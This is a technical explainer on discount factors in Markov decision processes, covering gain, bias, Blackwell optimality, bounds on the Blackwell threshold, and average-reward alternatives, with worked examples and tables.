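When planning with γ = 0.75, the driver loses 1.6 percent and the robot loses 49 percent. The driver's policy at that discount factor already spends most of the time in area 2, and the last policy change raises average pay only from 13.15 to 13.34 per trip. For the robot, choosing the better errand doubles the average reward.

Other switches lose most of the possible gain, or more than all of it. The agent that stays at the left end of the corridor loses 86 percent at a discount factor of 0.99. Among the three offers of money, the deposit loses only 10 percent at 0.99, but the loan turns a possible gain of 1 into a loss of 1.90.

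The breakpoints alone don't determine how much a planner loses by choosing the wrong option. In the chain with breakpoints at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a planner that chooses the chain loses 9 percent of the single reward's value at an evaluation factor of 0.99. The single reward is worth 1. If we change the chain's rewards so that its value differs from 1 by a hundred times as much at every γ, all four breakpoints stay the same, but the chain is worth about −8 at 0.99. A planner with γ = 0.7 still chooses the chain, and now loses nine times the single reward's value.

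It is more informative to plan with several discount factors and then calculate each resulting policy's value under the evaluation factor. For a small MDP with a known model, the calculation means solving one set of linear equations per policy. It would show that the choice between 0.6 and 0.99 makes little difference in the taxi problem, and that the mail is worth almost twice as much as the printer in the robot problem.

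## What do average-reward and Blackwell optimality ask for instead?

The taxi and errand comparisons used γ = 0.99 to evaluate every policy, a reasonable but arbitrary choice. A designer who gives later rewards the same weight as earlier ones needs a way to compare policies at γ = 1, where total rewards are often infinite. Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, treated this case as the limit of discounted problems as γ approaches 1. The limit yields several criteria, which differ mainly in how they handle delays and temporary losses.

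### Gain and bias

The gain g of a policy is its long-run average reward per step. If r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the expected rewards from a given starting state, then

g = limit of (r₀ + r₁ + … + r₍T−1₎)/T as T grows

The bias b is the total by which the rewards exceed or fall short of the gain before the policy settles into its long-run behaviour:

b = (r₀ − g) + (r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + …

If the rewards cycle forever, this running total may never settle, and the bias b is then its average. For example, the machine that alternates between rewards of 1 and 0 has a gain of 1/2. Starting from the rewarding state, the running total alternates between 1/2 and 0, so the bias is 1/4.

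Both numbers are contained in the discounted value. Writing each reward as g + (r − g) splits the discounted sum into two parts:

v_γ = (g + γg + γ²g + …) + [(r₀ − g) + γ(r₁ − g) + γ²(r₂ − g) + …]

The part in round brackets adds up to g/(1−γ). In the part in square brackets, every weight approaches 1 as γ does, and the sum approaches b. Therefore

v_γ = g/(1−γ) + b + e(γ)

where the remainder e(γ) vanishes as γ approaches 1.

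In the corridor, the agent that walks to the right end gets nothing for 100 steps and then 1 per step, so its gain is 1 and its bias is −100. Its discounted value breaks down as follows:

| γ | g/(1−γ) | Bias | Remainder | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | −100 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | −100 | 4.8 | 904.8 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | −100 | 0.5 | 9,900.5 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, gain and bias cancel, so the remainder makes up the whole value. Gain and bias describe the value well only when the effective horizon is much longer than the walk.

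If two policies differ even slightly in gain g, the difference in g/(1−γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1 and eventually outweighs everything else. Bias matters only if the gains are equal.

### Breaking ties

Two policies can also have the same gain and the same bias. In 1969, the operations researcher Arthur Veinott extended the expansion to a full series in powers of (1−γ)/γ and used it to define a ladder of criteria. As Dewanto and Gallagher present it, a policy π* is n-discount optimal if, for every other policy π and every starting state,

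limit of [v_γ(π*) − v_γ(π)] / (1−γ)ⁿ ≥ 0 as γ approaches 1

For n = −1, this means multiplying the difference in value by 1−γ, which leaves only the gain, so a (−1)-discount optimal policy is a gain-optimal one. For n = 0, a policy must also have the highest bias among the gain-optimal policies. Each higher n compares the policies that are still tied on the next term of the series. According to *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025), each later term is the bias the policy would have if the reward in every state were minus the previous term. A policy therefore does better on the term after bias if it collects its excess reward early.

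Blackwell-optimal policies, which are optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1, are at the top of the ladder and pass every level. Veinott showed that a policy is Blackwell optimal if it passes every level up to n equal to the number of states. Allamigeon and colleagues proved that, for integer rewards of limited size, it is enough to pass every level up to one that grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of states.

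Here is how the criteria rank some simple reward streams:

| Stream A | Stream B | By gain | By gain, then bias | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for 100 steps, then 1 forever | 0.05 forever | A | A | A |
| 1 forever | 0 for 100 steps, then 1 forever | Tie | A | A |
| 100, then 1 forever | 1 forever | Tie | A | A |
| 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 1.5, 2, 0, 2, 0, … | Tie | B | B |
| 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, … | Tie | Tie | A |
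| 2, then 0 forever | 1, 1, then 0 forever | Tie | Tie | A |

The last row is based on an example from Martin Puterman's textbook on MDPs, in which two policies collect the same total of 2 at different times. Here the discounted values are 2 and 1+γ. The difference, 1−γ, goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, so the biases are equal. Dividing the difference by 1−γ leaves 1, so stream A is better at n = 1, as it is at every γ below 1.

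Blackwell optimality ranks the earlier of two equal totals higher, even though people often describe it as the undiscounted criterion. This is because its definition uses only discount factors below 1, which reduce the value of later rewards. But timing only breaks ties. A reward of 2.001 after a million steps still ranks above a reward of 2 now, because its discounted value is higher once γ is within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of 1.

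Timing can affect bias too, even when the agent keeps returning to the same states. Lewis and Puterman, in *Bias Optimality*, describe this as implicit discounting. Suppose a machine is either ready or in service. Service earns nothing and has a 50% chance of ending at each step, so it lasts two steps on average. Running the machine hard earns 3 and always leads to service. Running it gently earns 2 and leads to service half the time. Both policies have a gain of 1, because on average hard running earns 3 every three steps and gentle running earns 2 every two. But from the ready state, hard running has a bias of 4/3 and gentle running has a bias of 1.

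Dewanto and Gallagher write that gain is a sufficient criterion when every policy keeps returning to every state, because a gain-optimal policy is then also Blackwell-optimal. The machine is a counterexample, since both policies keep returning to both states and both are gain-optimal, but hard running has the higher value at every γ below 1, so the other policy is not Blackwell-optimal.

The ladder is hard to use in practice because it depends on exact ties, which no one can confirm from data. Boone and Tuynman give an example in which one policy earns 2 per step in the long run and another earns 2+θ, where θ is unknown and close to zero. The first policy is better if θ is exactly zero, because it earns more at the start, but the second is better if θ is even slightly positive. Boone and Tuynman present a learning algorithm that treats near-ties as ties and becomes stricter as data accumulate.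 Its chance of recommending the wrong policy falls to zero, but in cases like this it can never stop and certify that its answer is right.

### Delays and endings

Gain is the long-run average reward, so no finite number of rewards affects it. Lewis and Puterman describe a warehouse manager who could use any ordering policy for any finite time, then switch to an optimal one and still achieve the maximum gain. An agent that maximizes only gain therefore has no reason to start following an optimal policy now instead of in a million steps.

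Bias reflects such a delay, because postponing a stream of rewards with gain g by one step lowers the bias by g. In the corridor, the walker postpones a reward of 1 per step by 100 steps, which gives the bias of −100. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) uses a result that derives the same amount from general principles. If a stream is delayed by one step and a reward c fills the empty step, the new stream can be at least as good as the original only if c is no less than the original's average reward.

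Gain is even less useful in tasks that end. The usual way to fit an episode into an infinite-horizon MDP is to add a final state that gives no reward and has no exit. As Dewanto and Gallagher point out, every policy then has a gain of zero, so a policy that wins a game has the same gain as one that loses it. A policy's bias, however, equals the expected total reward of the episode.

They also describe another model, in which the final state sends the agent back to the start for a new episode. Gain then measures reward per step over many episodes, not reward per episode. Suppose one way of playing scores 10 points in 9 steps, another scores 15 points in 19, and the reset takes one step. The gains are 1 and 0.75 points per step, so the gain-optimal player chooses the shorter game, even though the longer one has the higher score.

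If the final state does give rewards, bias also depends on when the agent gets there. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) uses another of Puterman's examples to show this. In the starting state, an agent can either take 10 and leave, or take 5 with a half chance of staying and choosing again. After leaving, it loses 1 per step forever. Always taking 5 and always taking 10 both have a gain of −1, and both collect 10 on average before leaving. But the agent that takes 5 stays for two steps on average and beats the gain by 6 in each, for a bias of 12. The agent that takes 10 beats the gain by 11 in its only step there, for a bias of 11. Taking 5 is better because it delays the losses by one step on average. A discounting agent prefers to take 5 only if γ is above 10/11.

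### The agent that never acts

Under some undiscounted criteria, an agent may put off a reward forever, which Hutter (2006) summarizes as "immortal agents are lazy". In an example from his *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, an agent gets nothing until it acts, then receives a single reward of (k−1)/k, where k is the step at which it acts. Waiting always makes the reward slightly larger, so an agent that lives for m steps and maximizes its total reward should act at the last step. As m grows, the best policy approaches never acting, which earns nothing, even though the agent could have earned a reward arbitrarily close to 1.

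Replanning with a short horizon doesn't help. An agent that always looks two steps ahead finds it better at every step to wait once more, so it keeps planning to act but never acts.

Gain can't rank the policies here, because a single reward adds nothing to a long-run average, so every policy has a gain of zero, including the one that never acts. Bias does rank the times at which the agent could act, but no time is best, because acting at step k+1 is always better than acting at step k.

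With a fixed γ below 1, the agent does act. Waiting from step k to step k+1 raises the discounted reward only if k² is less than 1/(1−γ), so the best time to act is roughly the square root of the effective horizon, or around step 10 at γ = 0.99, step 32 at 0.999 and step 100 at 0.9999. Because the best time gets later as γ approaches 1, no single policy is optimal for every γ close to 1, and the problem has no Blackwell-optimal policy.

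Hutter considers giving the reward at step k a weight of about 1/k², counting from the start of the agent's life. The agent's horizon then grows in proportion to its age, and the agent still carries out the plans it makes. The designer also doesn't have to choose one time scale for the agent's whole life.

### When does a Blackwell-optimal policy exist?

Hutter's example needs infinitely many states, because the reward depends on how long the agent has waited. Blackwell proved that the problem can't occur in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, because some policy is optimal for every γ between a threshold below 1 and 1 itself. This follows from the finite number of breakpoints in the previous section, since a policy that is optimal just above the last one stays optimal up to 1.

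A Blackwell-optimal policy must have the highest gain, because a policy with higher gain would have a higher discounted value once γ was close enough to 1. Blackwell's proof doesn't show how to find such a policy or how close to 1 γ must be for it to be optimal. Veinott later gave an algorithm that finds one by improving a policy under successively stricter optimality criteria.

Some problems with infinitely many states do have Blackwell-optimal policies. The lecture notes *Blackwell Optimality* describe a queue with two classes of customers, in which the server can't interrupt a service and any number of customers may be waiting. At some interest rates, it is best never to serve the less valuable customers, so that the server is free when a more valuable one arrives. At every low enough interest rate, it is best to serve them whenever no one more valuable is waiting, so this policy is Blackwell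 optimal. Hordijk and Yushkevich (1999), in *Blackwell optimality in the class of stationary policies in Markov decision chains*, proved that such policies exist for a class of problems with continuous states. But Pitera and Stettner note that, without further assumptions about how the process mixes, there are counterexamples even when the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

A Blackwell-optimal policy can also fail to exist in finite problems that aren't ordinary MDPs, such as some of the robust models from the previous section. If the agent can't observe the state directly, it effectively plans over infinitely many possible beliefs about the state. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille proved a weaker result for this case in *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*. For any tolerance ε > 0, a single strategy stays within ε of the best value at every γ close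 enough to 1.

### Choices the agent can't undo

When an agent makes a permanent choice, its gain depends only on where it ends up, not on what happens along the way. If it could end up in several different situations, the gain is the average of their long-run rewards, weighted by how likely each situation is.

Hutter mentions losing an arm as an example of an irreversible event. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step with two arms and 0.9 with one. If a technician can replace the arm after a thousand steps, losing it once has no effect on gain. If no one can ever replace it, gain falls by 0.1, and no finite reward can compensate for this. The same is true under Blackwell optimality, which compares gain first. Blackwell optimality also counts the temporary loss, which lowers the bias by 100. But a Blackwell-optimal agent would accept even a loss that took a billion steps to repair if this were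 the only way to avoid a permanent loss of 0.001 per step.

The criteria also add no penalty for risking an irreversible outcome. Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed reward of 1 per step forever and a gamble with a 51 percent chance of 2 per step forever and a 49 percent chance of nothing. The gamble has a gain of 1.02, so it is both gain-optimal and Blackwell-optimal. A designer who objects to a 49 percent chance of permanent failure has to change the rewards or use a criterion that accounts for risk.

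### Which judgements about the long run do these criteria fit?

One way to compare two reward streams without discounting is to check whether the running total of one eventually stays ahead of the other's, which economists call overtaking. But neither stream may ever stay ahead. In the fifth row of the table of reward streams, the totals are 2, 2, 4, 4, … and 1, 3, 3, 5, …, so the lead changes at every step. Jonsson uses a problem of this kind to show that an overtaking-optimal policy need not exist. For finite MDPs, averaging the difference between the running totals over time gives a criterion that always has an optimal policy and is equivalent to ranking policies by gain and then bias.

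Jonsson also asks which principles would justify this ranking, and uses five:

- Raising the reward at any step, without lowering any other, makes a stream better.
- Exchanging the rewards of two steps makes no difference.
- If one stream is better than another whenever both are cut off at the same, sufficiently late step, it is at least as good overall.
- Putting the same reward in front of two streams doesn't change which is better.
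- Adding the same stream of rewards to both doesn't change it either.

Jonsson proved a result about policies that always act the same way in the same state. If a criterion satisfies all five principles, any policy it selects as optimal from this group is also optimal when policies are compared by gain and then by bias. Gain alone violates the first principle, because improving the rewards at a finite number of steps doesn't change the gain. Blackwell optimality violates the principle about exchanging rewards, because it ranks a reward of 2 now above a reward of 2 later.

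Whether that violation is a fault depends on what the rewards represent. If each reward is the welfare of a different generation, swapping two of them only changes which generation is better off, and many people would think it unfair to prefer the earlier one. Jonsson notes that concerns about fairness and sustainability have traditionally ruled out both discounting and average reward in this setting. Bias seems the best fit here. If the rewards are deliveries to one customer, most people would want the same goods sooner, and Blackwell optimality breaks ties in favor of earlier delivery.

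Under all of these criteria, a permanent improvement outweighs any temporary loss, which is harder to defend for a machine that won't last forever. Suppose the operators of the industrial process from the first section could pay 10,000 now to earn an extra 0.01 per hour. The investment raises the gain, so it is optimal by gain, by gain and then bias, and by Blackwell optimality. But it would take a million hours, or 114 years, to pay for itself, and the process is expected to last only about 56 years. On average, the investment would return about 4,900, less than half its cost. The operators should evaluate it with the discount factor that matches the real risk of termination, and turn it down.

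## How close to one must the discount factor be to recover the long-run policy?

Most planning software solves discounted problems, so a designer who wants the long-run policy might set γ very close to 1 and hope the result is Blackwell-optimal. In a finite MDP, this works for every γ above some threshold below 1. But the designer has to find a value that is certain to be above that threshold, and then solve the problem with it.

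### Why "optimal from here on" is not enough

Grand-Clément and Petrik write γ(π) for the smallest discount factor from which a Blackwell-optimal policy π stays optimal all the way to 1. Even with a discount factor above γ(π), a solver can return a policy that isn't Blackwell-optimal, though they point out that several papers treat γ(π) as a safe setting. Among their three offers of money, cash is the only Blackwell-optimal choice and stays optimal from γ = 1/2 upward. At γ = 3/4, the deposit is worth exactly as much as cash, so a solver may return the deposit.

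At discount factors above γ(π), other policies can tie with π but never beat it. A policy that isn't Blackwell-optimal can tie only at isolated discount factors, but most solvers stop at some tolerance, so they can pick the wrong policy near those values as well as at them. Using the definition to choose a discount factor is also circular, because computing γ(π) requires the policy the designer is looking for.

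The Blackwell threshold avoids both problems. It is the smallest discount factor above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal, so it depends on the decision problem rather than on a particular policy. For the three offers, it is 3/4. The designer can use any γ known to be larger than the threshold without computing its exact value.

No single γ is large enough for every problem. In the corridor, the threshold is about 0.970 when the walk takes 100 steps, 0.997 when it takes 1,000 and 0.9997 when it takes 10,000. Denis proved that in problems like this one, a designer who knows the distance and both rewards can calculate a safe γ. If the designer knows only two of these three facts, then for any γ they pick, some problem consistent with those facts has a discounted-optimal policy that isn't even gain-optimal.

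### Whole numbers keep the roots apart

Grand-Clément and Petrik derived an upper bound on the threshold that assumes nothing about how the states connect. It does assume that all rewards and probabilities are fractions with a common denominator m. Their argument has four steps:

1. Above the last γ at which the values of any two policies cross, the ranking of the policies can't change. The threshold is therefore no higher than the last crossing.
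2. Each crossing is a root of the polynomial described earlier, which has degree N = 2n−1 for n states and always has a root at 1.
3. Multiplying the polynomial by m²ⁿ turns its coefficients into whole numbers. Their absolute values add up to at most L = 2n · r · m²ⁿ · 4ⁿ, where r is the largest numerator of any reward.
4. Two different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients can't be arbitrarily close together. A theorem that Siegfried Rump published in 1979 gives a minimum distance, so the last crossing is at least that far below 1.

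The fourth step is easiest to see for a polynomial of degree 1. If a and b are whole numbers no larger than 1,000, the root of aγ − b is b/a, and the closest it can come to 1 from below is 999/1,000. Higher degrees allow closer roots, but there is still a limit. The resulting bound is

Blackwell threshold < 1 − 1 / ( 2 N^(N/2+2) (L+1)^N )

With 10 states, m = 10 and reward numerators of at most 10, rewards run from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Then N is 19 and L is about 2 × 10²⁸. The bound guarantees that γ is close enough to one only if 1−γ is at most about 10⁻⁵⁵³, which means a γ with about 553 nines after the decimal point.

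### Solving a problem with 553 nines

At this γ, value iteration would need about 10⁵⁵⁴ sweeps to cut its error by a factor of 1,000. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so it would round γ to exactly 1, and value iteration would no longer be guaranteed to converge.

Linear programming can solve the same problem in a reasonable time. It looks for the smallest values v that satisfy

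v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)

for every state and action. With 10 states and 2 actions this gives 20 inequalities in 10 unknowns, and γ is just one of the numbers in them. The time that the best general methods take is polynomial in the number of digits needed to write the problem down, whereas the bound for value iteration grows with 1/(1−γ) itself. Going from 10 to 20 states raises the number of nines from about 553 to about 2,166, which is manageable, but it multiplies the number of sweeps by more than 10¹⁶⁰⁰.

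The solver has to carry all those digits. If the best policies earn 1 per step, their values are about 10⁵⁵³. Two policies with the same gain differ only by their bias and smaller terms, so their values agree in roughly the first 550 digits.

The bound on the number of rounds policy iteration needs also grows with 1/(1−γ), but this bound can be too pessimistic. Policy iteration never returns to a policy it has left, so with 10 states and 2 actions it must finish within 1,024 rounds at any γ, provided each round solves its equations with enough numerical precision.

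Grand-Clément and Petrik conclude that their reduction finds Blackwell-optimal policies in polynomial time. An older method already did so by solving 3(n+1) linear programs in sequence for a problem with n states. The reduction's advantage is that it works with any exact solver for discounted problems, so improvements to those solvers also help find Blackwell-optimal policies.

### A much smaller bound

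In 2026, Allamigeon and colleagues greatly reduced the bound with two changes to the argument. They compare only policies that differ in a single state, which lowers the degree of the polynomials from 2n−1 to n−1. They also replace γ with the interest rate ρ, where γ = 1/(1+ρ), so they need to bound the roots away from 0 instead of 1.

Keeping roots away from 0 takes only a short argument, due to Cauchy. Suppose that b₀ + b₁ρ + b₂ρ² + … = 0, where the coefficients are whole numbers no larger than B in absolute value. If b₀ isn't zero, it is at least 1 in size. But when ρ is below 1/(2B), the other terms add up to less than 1, so they can't cancel b₀. (If b₀ is zero, one can divide the equation by ρ and start again.)

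Let M be the common denominator of the transition probabilities, and multiply the rewards so that they become whole numbers of size at most W. The effective horizon at the threshold is then at most

1 + 4 W M^(n−1) C

where C is the number of ways to choose half of n+1 things, rounding down. In the example with 10 states, W and M are both 10 and C is 462, so a horizon of about 2 × 10¹³ steps is enough. This γ fits into ordinary computer arithmetic. Value iteration is still slow, needing about ten months at a billion operations a second just to cut the error a thousandfold.

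### A lock with ten states

The bound can't shrink much further, because Allamigeon and colleagues also constructed a problem that needs almost as long a horizon. In this problem, the agent can wait at the start for a reward of 0 or try to open a lock, which gives a reward of −19. An attempt succeeds only if nine random events in a row go the right way, each with probability 1/10. Any failure sends the agent back to the start. Once the lock is open, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step forever.

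Each attempt to open the lock has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, so the agent gives up an average of 19 billion units of reward before it opens. This is worthwhile only for an agent that gives full weight to about 19 billion steps of later reward, so the threshold discount factor corresponds to an effective horizon of about 2 × 10¹⁰ steps.

| 10 states, W = 10 | Effective horizon |
|---|---|
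| Always enough, by the bound of Grand-Clément and Petrik (M = 10) | about 10⁵⁵³ |
| Always enough, by the bound of Allamigeon and colleagues (M = 10) | about 2 × 10¹³ |
| Needed for the lock (M = 10) | about 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Always enough for the highest gain if no transition is random | about 6,600 |

Earlier work had already shown that the required horizon, 1/(1−γ), can grow exponentially with the number of states n. Boros and colleagues (2013) and Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan (2025) built problems in which it must grow roughly like 2^(n/3), doubling with every three states added. In the lock it grows like M^(n−1), so it doubles with every added state even when each event is a coin toss. The two policies in the lock also have different gains, so a designer who cares only about gain needs the same horizon.

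The lock example depends on random transitions. If all transitions are deterministic, a horizon that grows with the cube of the number of states, n, is enough to find a gain-optimal policy. Blackwell optimality can require a longer horizon even in this case. For rewards of fixed size, the best upper bound on that horizon grows like e raised to a multiple of √n log n, while the worst known examples grow like e raised to a multiple of (n log n)^(1/3). Allamigeon and colleagues list this gap as an open problem. For random transitions, they leave open whether the factor C in their bound is necessary. They also ask which classes of problems have a horizon at the threshold that grows only polynomially. The polynomials in their proof are already about as small as they can be, so better bounds will need a different approach.

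All of these bounds cover the worst case, and a particular problem may need a far shorter horizon. For the corridor, which has 101 positions and no randomness, the bound for gain-optimal policies puts the required horizon at up to 14 million steps, but 34 steps are enough.

There is also evidence that bad cases without randomness are fragile. In *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026) take a deterministic problem designed by an adversary and add a little random noise to every reward. A version of policy iteration that restarts with γ = 1 − e^(−k) for increasing k solves the noisy problem in polynomial time on average. Their result covers two-player games, which include deterministic MDPs as a special case, but they cite a proof that policy iteration has no such guarantee when transitions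 are random. Noise in the rewards also wouldn't help much with the lock, whose horizon is long because success is so rare.

### More data can push the guarantee further away

So far, we have assumed that the designer knows the model exactly. If the probabilities are instead estimated as frequencies from a dataset, their common denominator M is the number of samples of each state-action pair. Increasing M from 10 to 1,000 in the 10-state example raises the horizon that the newer bound guarantees is long enough from 2 × 10¹³ to about 2 × 10³¹. The horizon grows even though the estimates improve, because a larger denominator allows smaller differences in value between policies.

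The example from Boone and Tuynman in the previous section, with long-run rewards of 2 and 2+θ per step, shows why this isn't just a weakness of the bound. Suppose the first policy earns an extra reward of 3 at the start. The second policy is better once θ/(1−γ) exceeds 3, so the horizon 1/(1−γ) at the threshold is 3/θ, or 3,000 steps for θ = 0.001 and 3 million for θ = 0.000001. The threshold for γ therefore approaches 1 as θ shrinks, but it is 0 when θ is exactly zero, because the first policy is then better at every γ. A learner can't determine from an estimate of θ, however precise, whether θ is zero or just very small.

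The algorithm from Boone and Tuynman avoids this problem because it uses no discount factor. It estimates gain, bias and the later terms directly. Its tolerance for near-ties after t steps is t^(−1/4), which is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. Sampling errors shrink faster, roughly like t^(−1/2), so real ties eventually fall within the tolerance and real differences fall outside it. This works in any MDP where the agent can reach every state from every other.

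Knowing when to stop is harder. Suppose the learner must announce a final answer and may be wrong at most 5 percent of the time. Boone and Tuynman proved that it can do this in finite time only if the MDP has exactly one Bellman-optimal policy. A policy is Bellman-optimal if, in every state, its action maximizes the immediate reward plus the average bias of the next state under that policy. Every such policy is gain-optimal, but it may not have the highest bias.

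The same condition applies if the learner only wants to certify a gain-optimal policy. In the example, both policies are gain-optimal when θ = 0, but the learner still can't commit to either, because the data never rule out a slightly positive or a slightly negative θ, and the sign determines which policy is the only gain-optimal one. The general proof is similar. If there are several Bellman-optimal policies, arbitrarily small changes to the model can make different ones the only gain-optimal policy.

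Exact ties are probably rare in practice, but near-ties cause similar trouble. If each observed reward contains noise with variance 1, it takes about a million samples to tell θ = 0.001 from zero, and about a trillion for θ = 0.000001.

### Above the threshold and still wrong

Even if the threshold is known, a learner can fail to find the long-run policy. At the threshold, a Blackwell-optimal policy ties with a worse one, so just above it their values are almost equal. In the corridor at γ = 0.971, walking is worth 1.82 and staying 1.72. A learner guaranteed only to come within 0.1 of the best value could therefore stay, which in the long run earns a twentieth as much reward per step as walking.

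Denis tested this on a small problem of the same kind, with a modest reward nearby and a larger one far away. The learning algorithm, delayed Q-learning, guarantees a nearly optimal discounted value with high probability. The two sets of five runs had these results:

| γ | Distance above the threshold | Allowed error in value | Steps of experience | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84724541 | less than 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.05 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | Stays at the small reward, 5 of 5 |
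| 0.85 | about 0.003 | 0.1 | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | Blackwell-optimal, 5 of 5 |

(The paper gives the second distance as about 0.015, which doesn't match its own discount factors.)

The failures are convincing because the algorithm met its guarantee and still ended with a policy that wasn't gain-optimal. The successes are harder to interpret. At γ = 0.85 the two policies' values differed by only 0.0025, a fortieth of the allowed error, so the guarantee didn't rule out staying there either. The algorithm may have succeeded only because it was more accurate than the guarantee required.

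### How much long-run reward can a discounted solution lose?

A designer who can accept a slightly lower average reward may not need the exact long-run policy. The required horizon then depends on the bias span, which is the difference between the highest and lowest bias of the best long-run policy across starting states. The span measures how much reward an agent can lose by starting in a bad state. In the corridor it is 100, because an agent that starts at the left end misses 100 steps of reward.

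Let g* be the best gain and assume that it is the same from every state. Suppose a policy's discounted value is within ε of the best in every state. Its gain then has a simple lower bound:

1. The best long-run policy has a discounted value of at least g*/(1−γ) − span from any state. The other policy's value is therefore at least g*/(1−γ) − span − ε.
2. If the starting state is drawn according to how often a policy visits each state in the long run, its expected reward is the same at every step and equals its gain. Its gain is therefore 1−γ times its average discounted value over those states.

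Together these give

loss of gain ≤ (1−γ) × (span + ε)

In the corridor with ε = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.1 per step at γ = 0.999. An agent that stayed would lose 0.95 per step, so any policy within this bound must walk. At γ = 0.971, the bound is 2.9, which is more than any policy can lose.

The loss depends on the span, not the threshold. In the example with θ, the span is a few units however small θ is, so a horizon of several hundred steps keeps the loss below about 0.01 per step, even if finding the exact policy would take a horizon of millions. The lock still needs a very long horizon to keep the loss small, because its span is about 2 × 10¹⁰.

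### Letting the horizon grow with the data

To use this formula, the designer has to know the span, and earlier methods for learning average-reward policies through discounting did assume this. Estimating it from data isn't a general solution, because in some problems even a rough estimate takes an impractical number of samples. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, found that the designer can often do without it by setting

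γ = 1 − 1/n

where n now counts the samples of each state-action pair, not the states.

The planner estimates a model from the samples, adds a 1/n chance at every step of jumping to one fixed state, and looks for the policy with the highest average reward. Rathnam and colleagues had already shown that lowering γ is equivalent to adding random jumps to a discounted model. This planner uses jumps instead of discounting, and the result is essentially the same as planning with an effective horizon of n.

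Let D be the diameter of the MDP, the average time the agent needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect, when it takes the fastest route. With high probability, the loss of gain is at most about

√(D/n)

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. No method can do much better in the worst case, and the designer doesn't need to know D. In the corridor D is 100, so 10,000 samples of each pair give a loss of roughly 0.1 per step at γ = 0.9999.

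Zurek and Chen also analyse a shorter horizon of √n, for which the loss is roughly span/√n. In the corridor, a loss of 0.1 then takes a million samples per pair, a hundred times as many as with the longer horizon. This version also works when the agent can never return to some of the states it passes through at the start, which makes D infinite but leaves the span finite.

In Jiang and colleagues' bound, the error in value due to model error grows with the square of the horizon. At a horizon of n, that bound is far above the largest possible total reward. Zurek and Chen prove that once n is large compared with D, the error grows only in proportion to the horizon, apart from logarithmic factors, so it hardly grows as a share of the largest possible total.

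This is consistent with the experiments in which a low γ worked best. With 25 samples per pair and a diameter of four steps, √(D/n) is 0.4 per step even before the constants, while the losses that Jiang and colleagues measured were a few percent. The guarantee is so loose that a shorter horizon can still do better when data are scarce. But with plenty of data, a designer has little reason to keep the horizon short.

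The guarantee also assumes that the planner knows the rewards and has a simulator that can produce n samples of any action in any state. An agent that has to explore the corridor by moving at random needs on the order of 10,000 steps to reach the right end once, and until then it has no samples from the state that makes the walk worthwhile.

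## What do discounted learning algorithms actually pursue, and should average reward replace discounting?

In a finite MDP, if the agent can choose its action in each state separately, some policy is at least as good as every other from every state. Large problems have too many states for that, so designers use function approximation, in which a neural network or another formula with relatively few parameters calculates the action for every state. A change that improves the agent's behaviour in one state can then worsen it in another. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that, with function approximation, discounting no longer defines a goal in continuing tasks, which have no natural end.

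### When no policy is best in every state

Suppose a machine sorts parts, one per step. At random, 70 percent of the parts are large and the rest are small. Sending a part left earns 1 if it is large and nothing if it is small, and sending it right does the opposite. A controller that can see the size gets every part right. But if its camera is too coarse to show the size, it has to treat all parts alike. At γ = 0.5, its two simplest policies have these values:

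| Policy | If the next part is large | If the next part is small |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Always right | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Each policy is better in one column, and choosing a side at random gives values in between, so no policy available to this controller is optimal.

Such conflicts also occur when the agent has a separate entry for every state, but there they do no harm. Naik (2024) explains in the lecture slides *Demystifying Discounting* that any policy that isn't optimal has a neighbour that is at least as good in every state and better in some. The agent can move from one such neighbour to the next until it reaches the optimal policy, without comparing two policies that conflict. With function approximation, this sequence of improvements can break down.

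The difficulty shrinks as γ rises. Always sending parts left earns 0.7 per step in the long run and always sending them right earns 0.3, so above γ ≈ 0.714 "always left" is better whatever the next part is. More generally, if each policy has the same gain from every state, the policy with the higher gain is better once γ is close enough to 1, but designers rarely know how close it must be. If half the parts were large, the two policies would have equal gains, and which one was better would depend on the next part at every γ.

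### Weighting states by how often the agent visits them

To rank any two policies, a designer needs one number for each. A natural choice is an average of the values of all the states, with each state weighted by d(s), the fraction of time the agent spends in s in the long run when it follows the policy. Call this average J. For a fixed policy, the value of a state is

v(s) = r(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s) v(s′)

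Multiplying by d(s) and adding up over all states gives

J = Σ d(s) r(s) + γ Σ [ Σ d(s) p(s′|s) ] v(s′)

where the inner sum runs over s and the one around it over s′. The first sum is the average reward per step, which is the gain g. The expression in square brackets is how often the agent arrives in s′, and in the long run this equals d(s′). The second term is therefore γJ, and

J = g + γJ, so J = g/(1−γ)

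For the sorting machine at γ = 0.5, "always left" gets 0.7 × 1.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 1.4, which is 0.7/(1−0.5).

Since 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, ranking policies by J gives the same order as ranking them by gain, whatever γ is. Naik and colleagues note that the same holds for any other fixed weights on delayed rewards, as long as the weights have a finite sum. They conclude that γ is a setting of the algorithm and should not be part of the problem's definition.

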